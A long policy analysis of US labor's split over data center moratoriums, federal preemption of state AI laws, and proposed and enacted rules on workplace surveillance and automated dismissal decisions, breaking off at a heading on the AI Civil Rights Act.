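In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause data center construction until the country has federal AI safeguards. About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions joined Sanders at the April press conference, but only two, from National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants, explicitly supported a slowdown. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, also attended and later said, "We did not call for the moratorium." The American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, endorsed the moratorium.

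The flight attendants' position is less clear. Bloomberg Law reported in June that they had not formally endorsed the moratorium, but Arria counted them among the bill's backers in August. Their president, Sara Nelson, argued that the country has to slow down to get rules in place before employers use AI to monitor or replace people. The nurses' union went further, with co-president Jamie Brown calling the growth of data centers a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights.

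The IBEW told its roughly 900,000 members in May to lobby Congress against any moratorium on data center projects and to ask for strong labor standards on them instead. It argued that a moratorium would destroy well-paid union jobs and cost communities tax revenue, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

Shuler, who represented both camps, called the split "a false choice" when asked about it at the National Press Club in April. The AFL-CIO's June resolution follows the same approach. Delegates repeated the federation's eight principles on AI and demanded that union labor build, operate and maintain data centers in the United States. They also wanted data centers to pay their fair share of energy and water costs, and tax breaks to come with labor standards. They did not ask for a pause. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026)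 reports that Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, opposed a pause and said it was possible to build data centers responsibly.

Nelson thought the resolution fell short. Labor standards for data center construction can improve working conditions for electricians, but they don't protect call center workers from the software that runs in the finished buildings. The resolution's AI principles include protections for call center workers, but it doesn't require those protections to be in place before construction goes ahead. Supporters of a pause want that requirement because they think AI companies will have less reason to accept rules once the data centers are built.

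The argument became more public in August, when Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, defended data centers in the *New York Times*. He argued that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots need them. This is a better defense of data centers in general than of the AI boom, since people were streaming films long before it. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* in September that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. But blocking new data centers wouldn't stop an employer from using the AI that existing ones already run.

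AFSCME, which signed the letter, raised a more local problem. Its *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution from its August convention, warns that the centers' demand for cooling water will put pressure on water utilities and municipalities, where many of the union's members work. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) proposes a compromise. It argues that public anger gives the construction unions leverage, which they could use to demand job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. That would require the unions to risk some of their own work for other people's jobs, and they had shown little sign of wanting to.

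They moved closer to the companies instead. In late September, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reported that a new group of AI companies and unions said it wanted to work with governments on data center standards. A month later, Bomey described the alliance more bluntly, as a partnership of trade unions with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums. Both descriptions can be true, since offering standards is one way to try to prevent a ban.

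After several local measures against data centers succeeded in the November elections, the organizer Stephen Lerner urged unions, in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), to join the opposition. Mills Rodrigo doubted that unions could make much use of the public mood unless they either reached agreement or overrode some of their most powerful members. The AFL-CIO has little power to override them, and Arthur Wheaton, a labor expert at Cornell University, told Bomey, "You aren't going to get all the unions to agree."

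## How a federal minimum would work alongside state laws

Every signer supported the letter's request for a federal minimum, which has little to do with labor's dispute over data centers. Whether a stricter state law would remain in force under a federal one depends on how Congress words the federal law and how judges interpret it.

A state law might bar employers from firing a worker on software's recommendation until a person has reviewed the case. If a warehouse's software recommended firing someone for picking items too slowly, a manager would have to look into it first, and might find that the worker's scanner had stopped working for two days. Without the law, the company could let the software send the dismissal on its own.

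### How a court decides whether a state law survives

If the company claimed that federal law overrode this review rule, a judge would first ask which federal law. It could be the Constitution, a statute, or a regulation that an agency issued under powers Congress gave it.

The judge would then look for express preemption, a passage stating which state laws Congress is displacing. If the passage covered all state laws on automated decision systems (software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people), it would override the review rule and the company would win. If it covered only laws on how companies build AI models, the rule would probably survive, because it governs how an employer uses the finished product.

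Without such a passage, the company could argue field preemption, the doctrine that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room to do so. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to immigrant registration in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). The argument would be hard to make about software and dismissals, which federal law barely regulates.

The company's remaining argument would be conflict preemption. The company would win if obeying both laws were impossible. For example, a federal privacy law might bar managers from seeing medical data while the state required the reviewer to examine everything the software had used. The federal law would then override the state rule, though probably only for the medical data. The company could also win by showing that the state rule was an obstacle to Congress's goals. This test is vaguer and gives judges more discretion.

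Judges have often assumed that Congress doesn't mean to displace state law in areas that states traditionally regulate, such as employment. But in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court declined to make that assumption about a statute with an express preemption clause. Unions therefore can't count on the assumption if Congress writes such a clause into an AI law.

A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal law leaves in force, so it can undo much of what a preemption clause does. If Congress preempted state laws on automated decisions but exempted state employment laws, the review rule would remain in force.

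Savings clauses can fail, though. Under the federal car safety law, a carmaker that met federal standards could still be liable under state common law. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. Similarly, if a federal AI law let employers choose between auditing their software and having a person review its decisions, a court might block a state law that required review because it removed that choice. A careful drafter would add that a stricter state rule does not conflict with the federal one.

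### Wage law and benefits law

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 has a simple savings clause that leaves higher state and local minimum wages in force, so the federal minimum wage acts as a floor. This approach works well for wages because anyone can see which of two minimums is higher.

Congress did almost the opposite for employee benefits in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which overrides state laws that "relate to" employers' benefit plans, with exceptions for state insurance law and some other laws. A state can therefore require health insurers to cover a treatment, which helps workers whose employers buy insurance. But the requirement doesn't help the many workers whose employers pay medical claims themselves, because ERISA bars states from treating those plans as insurance companies.

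Hawaii's experience shows how hard it is to get around ERISA. In 1974 the state passed a law requiring most employers to provide health insurance. Federal courts held that ERISA preempted it, and Hawaii could enforce it again only because Congress passed an exemption in 1983. The exemption covers the law more or less as it stood in 1974, so Hawaii can't improve it much without going back to Congress. This is roughly the kind of "static" federal framework the letter warns about.

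### The review rule under a floor, a ceiling and a moratorium

Suppose Congress required employers only to tell workers when software had recommended their dismissal. The table shows what the warehouse worker would get in each case.

| Federal law | In a state with the review rule | In a state with no AI law |
|---|---|---|
| None | Review | Nothing |
| Notice requirement, as a floor | Notice and review | Notice |
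| Notice requirement, as a ceiling | Notice | Notice |
| Moratorium | Nothing until it expires | Nothing |

For workers in the state with no AI law, a federal floor and a federal ceiling are equally good. A ceiling hurts only workers whose state has done more than Congress. A ceiling that required human review would leave workers in most states better off than a floor that required only notice. The choice between a floor and a ceiling therefore matters most when the federal rule is weak.

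Shuler (2025) warned House members that preemption would halt legislative work in most states and roll back protections already enacted. That is true of a moratorium or a broad ceiling on state rules, but a law that preempted only state rules on building AI models would leave the review rule in place.

The 2025 moratorium would have affected the review rule. *How Banning State Regulation of AI Harms Workers* (Steffens and Sanders, 2025) pointed out that the moratorium's definition of AI included automated decision-making systems. According to the AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*, the House version exempted state rules that carried criminal penalties. A state could therefore have kept the review rule only by making it a crime to skip the review. The AFL-CIO objected that this would have left workers relying on prosecutors, with no rights they could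 enforce themselves.

A floor for AI is also harder to write than a floor for wages, because AI rules can differ in kind. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed "floor preemption" for a federal AI bill, which would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require a review by any manager before a dismissal, while Congress required a review by a trained reviewer within 30 days afterward. Neither rule is clearly more protective. Congress could avoid the comparison by requiring employers to follow both rules where possible.

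### The December 2025 executive order

With his executive order, Trump tried to get some of the effect of preemption without a statute. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider whether they could require states that receive grants not to pass such laws, or to promise not to enforce them while the grant lasted.

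Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. He told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. White House advisers were to draft a proposal for Congress that wouldn't override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own use of AI. Trump left room for other exceptions but didn't mention workers.

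None of this cancels a state law, because an order to federal agencies is not a statute. The order could lead to preemption if an agency issued a valid regulation under an existing statute, or if the task force persuaded a judge that existing federal law displaced a state law. Until then, the warehouse would still have to follow the review rule.

The FTC has come closest to a preemption argument. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme, Broadband Breakfast reported. The argument relies on conflict preemption, because a company can't obey both laws if a state forces it to make its model give false answers and federal law forbids deceiving customers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the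 FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement also lacks the legal force of a regulation, so a judge wouldn't have to follow it. The theory wouldn't apply to the review rule anyway, since a manager who checks a worker's scanner doesn't make the software's output less truthful.

In April 2026 the administration challenged a state AI law in court, apparently for the first time since the order. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued on April 9 to block Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI, and the federal government intervened, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that Colorado's law was the only state law Trump had singled out in the order.

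The Justice Department argued that the Colorado AI Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races or sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The complaint did not mention effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, although Trump had suggested interstate commerce as one of the grounds. The law firm added that the Commerce Department had still not released its list of onerous laws, which was due on March 11.

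Congress can use a savings clause to protect a state law from preemption, but it could not have protected one from an equal protection ruling, because a federal statute can't save a state law that violates the Constitution. However, a rule that gives every worker the same review is unlikely to be struck down on equal protection grounds.

A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's AI law on April 27, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled on the merits. In late November, it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC would get a ruling on its theories before Congress passed a statute.

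The letter says the order "purports to block states from protecting their own residents". "Purports" is fair, since the order can't void a law, but Trump didn't claim that it could. He told agencies to sue and to withhold money. The signers also complained that the order offered "no federal alternative", which was true in December, when the administration had only promised a proposal. By April the White House had published one, and the signers criticized it in their next sentence.

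Their claim that the order "blatantly infringes on states' rights" is less certain. HR Dive reported that critics have called the order "likely unconstitutional", but no court has decided. A lawsuit alone doesn't infringe on a state's rights, since the state can defend its law. Withholding grants is more legally doubtful, because Congress controls federal spending and agencies generally can't add conditions that Congress didn't authorize.

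### The March 2026 White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under this proposal, states could no longer regulate how companies develop AI, or penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, including those that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers. They would also keep control of zoning for data centers and of their own use of AI.

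The framework's most important line for employers is that states should not "unduly burden" people's use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason except those the law specifically prohibits, such as race. Dismissing someone for working too slowly is usually lawful, so the framework could block a state rule that requires review of a dismissal only when software recommended it. The state could argue that a short review isn't an undue burden, and a court would have to decide.

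A state could get around this by requiring a manager to review every dismissal, whether or not software was involved. That would be a law of general applicability, which the White House wants to leave in force. But it would also burden employers who don't use AI, contrary to the plan's aim of reducing regulation. States could probably keep the narrower rule for their own employees, since they would still control how their agencies use AI. A state agency clerk might then have a right to a manager's review that a warehouse worker lacks.

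The White House framework would displace state rules on dismissals without putting a federal rule in their place. Its chapter on workers covers training and research, and the White House wanted Congress to expand AI training by "non-regulatory methods". For a worker facing dismissal by software, the framework would therefore be more like a moratorium on state rules with no end date than a federal ceiling. The letter's claim that the framework would "severely curtail" states' ability to regulate AI is fair for rules like these, but too strong for ordinary discrimination law, which would still apply when an employer used software.

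### Colorado's retreat

The letter's case for a federal minimum depends partly on states using their freedom to pass stronger protections. Colorado went further than most states in 2024, when it passed what supporters billed as the country's first comprehensive AI law, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law would have required companies that used AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent discrimination, including impact assessments (written reviews of the harm a system might do). But it never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on May 14.

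The new law drops the impact assessments. EPIC complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The remaining provisions mostly involve telling people what happened and letting them challenge it. The law applies from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

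Suppose a Colorado warehouse dismisses the slow picker in February 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the company must have told the worker beforehand that it uses software in such decisions, which it can do through a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of the dismissal, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. The worker can then ask for a review by a trained person who can reverse the decision and who must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the software's output.

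That is a demanding definition of review, but the worker gets it only after losing the job and "to the extent commercially reasonable". If the company refuses, the worker can't sue under this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Workers keep their existing right to sue for discrimination, and employers can't use the software as an excuse.

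It is unclear whether the law covers dismissals. Its definition of an adverse outcome includes decisions that terminate someone's access to an opportunity, which suggests that it does. But the law defines the employment it covers as that which "creates or may create" an employer-employee relationship, and a company could argue that this means only hiring. The attorney general has until January 1 to adopt rules on how the review rights work, and those rules could settle the question.

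Colorado is good evidence against assuming that states will protect workers if Congress leaves them alone, although the state did face federal pressure. Goodwin lists the administration's preemption efforts among the pressures behind the change, along with wider worries about overregulation and the European Union's decision to delay its own AI law. After the lawsuit, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. But federal pressure can't be the whole explanation, because legislators had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before the order. The replacement had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

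Colorado strengthens the signers' case for a national baseline by showing that states can weaken worker protections as well as fail to adopt them. If federal law had required impact assessments, Colorado employers would have had to carry them out whatever the legislature did. A federal law that required only notice would not have preserved that obligation.

### State workplace laws in late 2026

By contrast, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI at work on September 30, 2026, after vetoing a bill on dismissals by software in 2025. One of the laws, Senate Bill 947, closely resembles the review rule. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, and if they rely on one primarily, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from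 AI risks* (2026). An Associated Press story that ABC News carried under the same headline described the law too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. The other three laws cover notices of AI-related mass layoffs and limits on workplace surveillance.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the AFL-CIO's state body, sponsored SB 947 and the layoff bill, and declared victory when Newsom signed them. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, had said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that the bill would be the first law of its kind in the country. In 2025, California also completed regulations on employment discrimination by AI, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*.

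A few other places have narrower rules. Illinois' ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026, and New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. In much of the country, a worker without a union contract has no right to have a person review the software's recommendation.

SB 947 would be an obvious candidate for preemption if Congress adopted the White House framework, because it restricts employers' use of software for something they could otherwise lawfully do. It would be much less likely to be preempted under the bill Trahan wants to amend, which has savings clauses for state rules on organizations and people that use AI.

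### The case for one national standard

Compliance cost is the administration's most practical argument. In the order, Trump complained that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. A large software company can pay lawyers to study each state's law and spread the cost over thousands of customers, but a ten-person company selling a scheduling program can't. The California Chamber of Commerce also cited compliance costs and possible penalties when it opposed SB 947 and the layoff bill.

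A federal floor would not remove this cost. Employers already have to track state and local minimum wages alongside the federal one, and they would have to do the same with AI rules. Supporters of the letter have to accept this cost if they want states to be able to go further.

Different state rules don't necessarily impose conflicting duties, which would be worse than extra cost. Colorado's law applies when software's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. California's review requirement applies when an employer relies primarily on software, so a company with warehouses in both states has to apply two tests. It could probably satisfy both states' review requirements if a trained manager with the power to overrule the software examined the evidence before any dismissal the software recommended. It would also have to send the notices Colorado requires.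 This is more work than complying with either law alone.

The interstate commerce argument is strongest for companies that build AI models. A developer may train one model and sell it everywhere, so a California rule about training can change what customers get in Texas. But when a warehouse fires a worker, the firing takes place in one state, no matter who wrote the software. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, reflects this difference. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

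Judges are also reluctant to strike down a state law just because it affects business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs. Congress, however, could preempt the review rule, because its power over interstate commerce covers most employment.

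The AFL-CIO answers the uniformity argument by calling states "the laboratories of democracy". Steffens and Sanders hoped that lessons from the states would inform federal law. Colorado's experience gives this some support, since the state could replace a troubled law without waiting for Congress. But there isn't much evidence from the states yet. Colorado repealed its first law before anyone could see whether it reduced discrimination, and nobody will know how the replacement works until employers have worked under it for a while.

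## Rules on workplace surveillance and automated decisions

The letter praises bills on civil rights and workplace surveillance but doesn't name them. That praise is its best clue to what should go into a federal minimum. Three bills fit the description well enough to suggest what the signers want, though the match is an inference.

### The bills the signers probably meant

On civil rights, the best match is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, both Democrats, introduced it on December 2, 2025. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, joined them at the announcement (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2025), and her organization later signed the letter. The signers may also have had in mind the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Clarke introduced in September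 2025 and which would make companies assess their algorithms and report to the FTC (congress.wiki, 2025).

The No Robot Bosses Act covers decisions that software makes or shapes. Representative Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced it on December 3, 2025, with Chris Deluzio, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, according to U.S. Congress' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025). Moylan's support makes the bill only weakly bipartisan, since delegates can't vote on final passage in the House.

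The Stop Spying Bosses Act has the most fitting subject, but apparently no bill of that name was before Congress on April 28. The previous House version expired on January 3, 2025, as did an earlier Senate version, according to BillTrack50's *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2024). Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in June 2026. The signers could still have meant it, because they praised members who "have introduced" legislation, and that wording also covers expired bills.

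*Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, announced Senate versions of both workplace bills seven weeks after the letter. Five of the eight organizations that endorsed the bills had signed the letter: the AFL-CIO, CWA, SEIU, the National Employment Law Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They may not have had these bills in mind when they signed it in April.

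| Bill | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| AI Civil Rights Act | H.R. 6356, Clarke, December 2, 2025 | S. 3308, Markey, December 2, 2025 |
| No Robot Bosses Act | H.R. 6371, Bonamici, December 3, 2025 | S. 4833, Markey, June 18, 2026 |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act | H.R. 9402, Deluzio, June 23, 2026 | S. 4831, Markey, June 18, 2026 |

All six versions were still in committee in August or September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB6371* (2025) and the site's entries for the other five.

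### From a scanner to a dismissal

All three bills deal with parts of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. It usually begins with collecting data. The definition in U.S. Congress' *Stop Spying Bosses Act* (2026) of the data an employer might collect includes time on breaks, emails, location, readings from thermal sensors, answers to a personality test and the way someone walks. Software turns some of this into a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and then either a manager or the software itself acts on the result.

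Suppose the warehouse worker whose scanner stopped working for two days has a target of 80 items an hour and picks 90 an hour for five days, including those two. If the software records the two days as zeros, it correctly calculates an average of 54 from wrong data. A manager who sees only that average has no reason to suspect the scanner.

The score can also mislead when the data are accurate. Measuring items per hour makes a worker who handles heavy boxes look slower than one who handles paperbacks. A rule that flags the slowest 5% always flags somebody, even in a week when everyone beats the target.

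Bias can enter at the same points. A speed score may penalize a pregnant worker who needs more bathroom breaks. A hiring program that learns from a company's past choices may favor people who resemble earlier hires. Removing race from the data doesn't necessarily help, because addresses and schools can still reveal it.

Since 1978, federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule to check for unequal results. They compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. If a résumé program advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 30 to 50, or 60%, which is below the threshold. The program would have needed to advance 40 Black applicants to reach 80%.

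The rule is a rough guide, since an employer below 80% may have a lawful explanation and one above it may still have discriminated. When the numbers are small, one or two people can move the ratio across the 80% threshold. Testing each tool separately can also miss a problem. If a résumé program and an automated interview each have a ratio of 85%, both pass, but their combined ratio is about 72%.

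### How much harm the research has found

The broadest evidence on monitoring comes from *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2022), which combined 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. Monitoring was associated with slightly higher stress (a correlation of about 0.1) and, on average, did not improve performance. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored more openly and less invasively. The stress effect is small, so it supports the unions only modestly. The performance result may be more awkward for employers, who usually justify monitoring as a way to raise productivity.

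An average across many kinds of work can hide much worse cases. In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate labor committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The staff relied on company documents and interviews with more than 130 workers, and described an internal Amazon study that linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon rejected the findings, including the staff's reading of that study. Even if the comparison is right, it can't separate the effect of monitoring from that of a fast pace, which a supervisor with a stopwatch could also enforce.

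Some monitoring makes work safer. *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors* (Hickman and Hanowski, 2011) studied two trucking companies that recorded risky moments on the road and had managers coach the drivers. After the coaching began, safety-related events per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. The study is old and the coaching may account for much of the drop, but a law banning the cameras would also have prevented the coaching.

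Markey cited a 2025 study in which AI résumé tools "almost never selected Black male names", according to GBH News' *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025). The description resembles Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), in which three language models matched more than 500 real résumés to job descriptions in nine occupations, with only the names changed. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of tests and women's names in 11%, and never favored Black men's names over white men's. These were general-purpose models, not finished hiring products, so the experiment shows a serious risk but not how many real applicants have been affected.

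Newer models can be biased in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several chatbots realistic hiring instructions and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12% in favor of Black and female candidates. Employers therefore can't assume they know whom a program will disadvantage, which is a good reason to test each system and to test again when the vendor changes the model.

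AI can also do part of the hiring process well. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human or an AI interviewer. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and 18% more of them started work. The random assignment makes this a strong result. It is also compatible with what the unions want, because human recruiters made the final decision in both groups.

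### What existing law covers

Employers already have to obey discrimination law when they use software. The No Robot Bosses Act lists seven such laws. One is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The others cover age, disability, genetic information, equal pay and pregnancy. Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 workers. It prohibits both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice excludes one group more often. An employer can defend such a practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but a worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

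Federal labor law also forbids most private employers from spying on union organizing, whether through cameras or supervisors. But no federal law gives private-sector workers a general right to know that software is rating them, to see their data, or to have a person check the result. Without those rights, the other laws are hard to use. For example, a rejected applicant who doesn't know that a program sorted the résumés is unlikely to discover that it did so unfairly.

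Another difficulty is establishing that existing law applies to software vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its hiring platform. Workday argued that it was not the employer. After a year of litigation, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that the company could be liable under existing law as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Workday denies discriminating.

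Enforcement has also weakened. In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Workers can still bring these cases, but they must find the evidence and a lawyer themselves, so who can sue matters nearly as much as what the new bills prohibit.

The table compares the House texts of the two workplace bills with the Senate text of the AI Civil Rights Act.

| | Stop Spying Bosses Act | No Robot Bosses Act | AI Civil Rights Act |
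|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Employers of 11 or more people, including contractors | Employers of 11 or more people, including contractors | Anyone who develops or commercially uses an algorithm for important decisions |
| Main bans | Collecting data on union activity, off-duty conduct and some personal matters; selling workers' data | Relying exclusively on software for an employment decision | Algorithms that discriminate, including unintentionally |
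| Disclosure | What the employer collects, why, who can see it and how it affects decisions | How the system works, in advance; the data and reasoning, within 7 days of a decision | Summaries of required evaluations; a notice of up to 500 words |
| Human review | None required; workers may correct data and request reconsideration | Before every decision that uses software, and again on appeal | Left to FTC rules, due within two years |
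| Who enforces it | Labor Department, states, workers and unions | Labor Department, states, workers and unions | FTC, states and individuals |

All three bills would leave stronger state protections in force, as the groups asked in their letter. *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* (Whitford, 2025) described the AI Civil Rights Act as a minimum standard that states can build on.

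### Limits on monitoring

The Stop Spying Bosses Act would allow monitoring for six purposes, including assessing performance, protecting safety and paying wages. The employer would have to show that it needed the data and had chosen the least invasive way to get it. This is stricter than a duty to inform workers. If a company wanted to put cameras over every packing table to prevent theft, it would have to consider whether one camera at the exit would be enough.

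The bill's definition of "periodic assessment" would change warehouse work in particular. An employer could collect data for a periodic assessment of performance, but the assessment would have to cover at least a full calendar day. A warehouse could probably still count each scan and total them at the end of a shift. It would have more trouble justifying a program that sends a warning after six idle minutes, unless it could tie the program to another purpose, such as safety.

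When Shuler endorsed the bills, she objected to employers collecting sensitive information without workers' consent. The House text relies on consent much less than her statement suggests, because it restricts what an employer may do with data even if the worker agrees. This is probably better, since a worker who needs the job may feel unable to refuse.

The text does require a worker's consent when an employer sends their data to a contractor, but this rule would be hard to follow because the worker must opt in to "the instance of the transfer". A company with 500 workers that sends their hours to an outside payroll firm every two weeks would need 13,000 approvals a year. Few privacy advocates would defend that result, and Congress could fix it by allowing standing consent or exempting payroll.

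Employers would have a more serious objection about security. The bill allows monitoring to protect a computer network, but that permission doesn't override its separate ban on collecting data about off-duty workers. Read literally, the ban could prevent a bank from recording that an employee's account had logged in at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, which its security team would want to know. The sponsors presumably meant to stop employers from tracking workers outside work. An exception for a company's own buildings and networks would allow such security records and preserve most of that protection.

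Safety monitoring would be easier to justify. A trucking company could keep cameras like those in the 2011 study running while drivers were on duty, as long as it disclosed them and no less invasive method would work. But it couldn't use the footage to look for union supporters.

The right to see and correct data is the most useful part of the bill for the worker with the broken scanner. After announcing a dismissal, the employer would have to identify the kinds of data it had used and give the worker at least seven days to review the data, fix errors and request reconsideration. The worker could point to the two days of zeros, but the bill wouldn't require the employer to agree, to suspend the dismissal during the review or to have a person consider the request.

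Workers could sue for at least $5,000 for each violation of the data limits or correction rights, and up to $40,000 for a willful or repeated one. An employer that failed to disclose monitoring would owe up to $500 per affected worker for a first violation. An employer that monitored 20 workers might take that risk, but one that monitored 20,000 could owe up to $10 million.

### Limits on automated decisions

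U.S. Congress' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) would add the human review that the surveillance bill lacks. It would ban relying "exclusively" on software and require someone with relevant experience to corroborate the software's output independently. That second requirement would make it harder for a manager to evade the ban by clicking "approve" on every recommendation without opening the scanner log. If the company still dismissed the picker, it would have to hand over a copy of the data within seven days, and a different person would have to hear the appeal.

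The Senate version is stricter in one respect, because it bars employers from relying "predominantly" on software, according to EPIC. Markey's office summarized this as a ban on relying on such systems at all, but that overstates the restriction, since an employer could still use a score as one consideration among several. The Senate bill would also make developers evaluate their systems. According to PolicyRisk's automated summary, *No Robot Bosses Act*, workers would get at least seven days' notice before an adverse decision, so the picker might be able to correct the record while still employed.

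Workers could also opt out of algorithmic management and have a human manager instead. This is the most ambitious part of the House bill, and its cost is the hardest to predict. If three people in a warehouse of 300 opted out, a supervisor could probably assign their work by hand. If 200 did, the company would need to hire more supervisors or redesign the job. The bill's supporters could reply that 200 refusals would be good evidence of a problem with the software. The bill covers contractors as well as employees, so workers for delivery and ride-hailing services could opt out too. That would be harder to accommodate, because the software that assigns work is most of the business.

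The Employer Handbook's *The No Robot Bosses Act*, a blog post for employers, called the proposed rules "sweeping". The definition of an automated decision system supports that description, since it includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions". A spreadsheet that ranks salespeople by revenue seems to qualify. Before using the ranking to award a bonus, a company with 11 workers would need to have the spreadsheet tested for discrimination, then pay an independent tester every year and publish the results, even though 11 people are too few for the four-fifths rule to reveal much.

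The cost is more reasonable for commercial software. The bill requires a test of the system, and it does not seem to stop a vendor from commissioning one test and sharing it with thousands of customers. A shared test would also have a much larger sample, but it might miss problems that appear at only one employer, such as one that sets an unusual cutoff score.

A narrower definition has its own problems. New York City requires bias audits only when a hiring tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Some of the other 373 may not have used such tools, but nobody outside the companies could tell which were exempt and which were breaking the law. Congress could avoid both problems by covering any software that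 scores or ranks people while exempting simple calculations that a manager could check by hand.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

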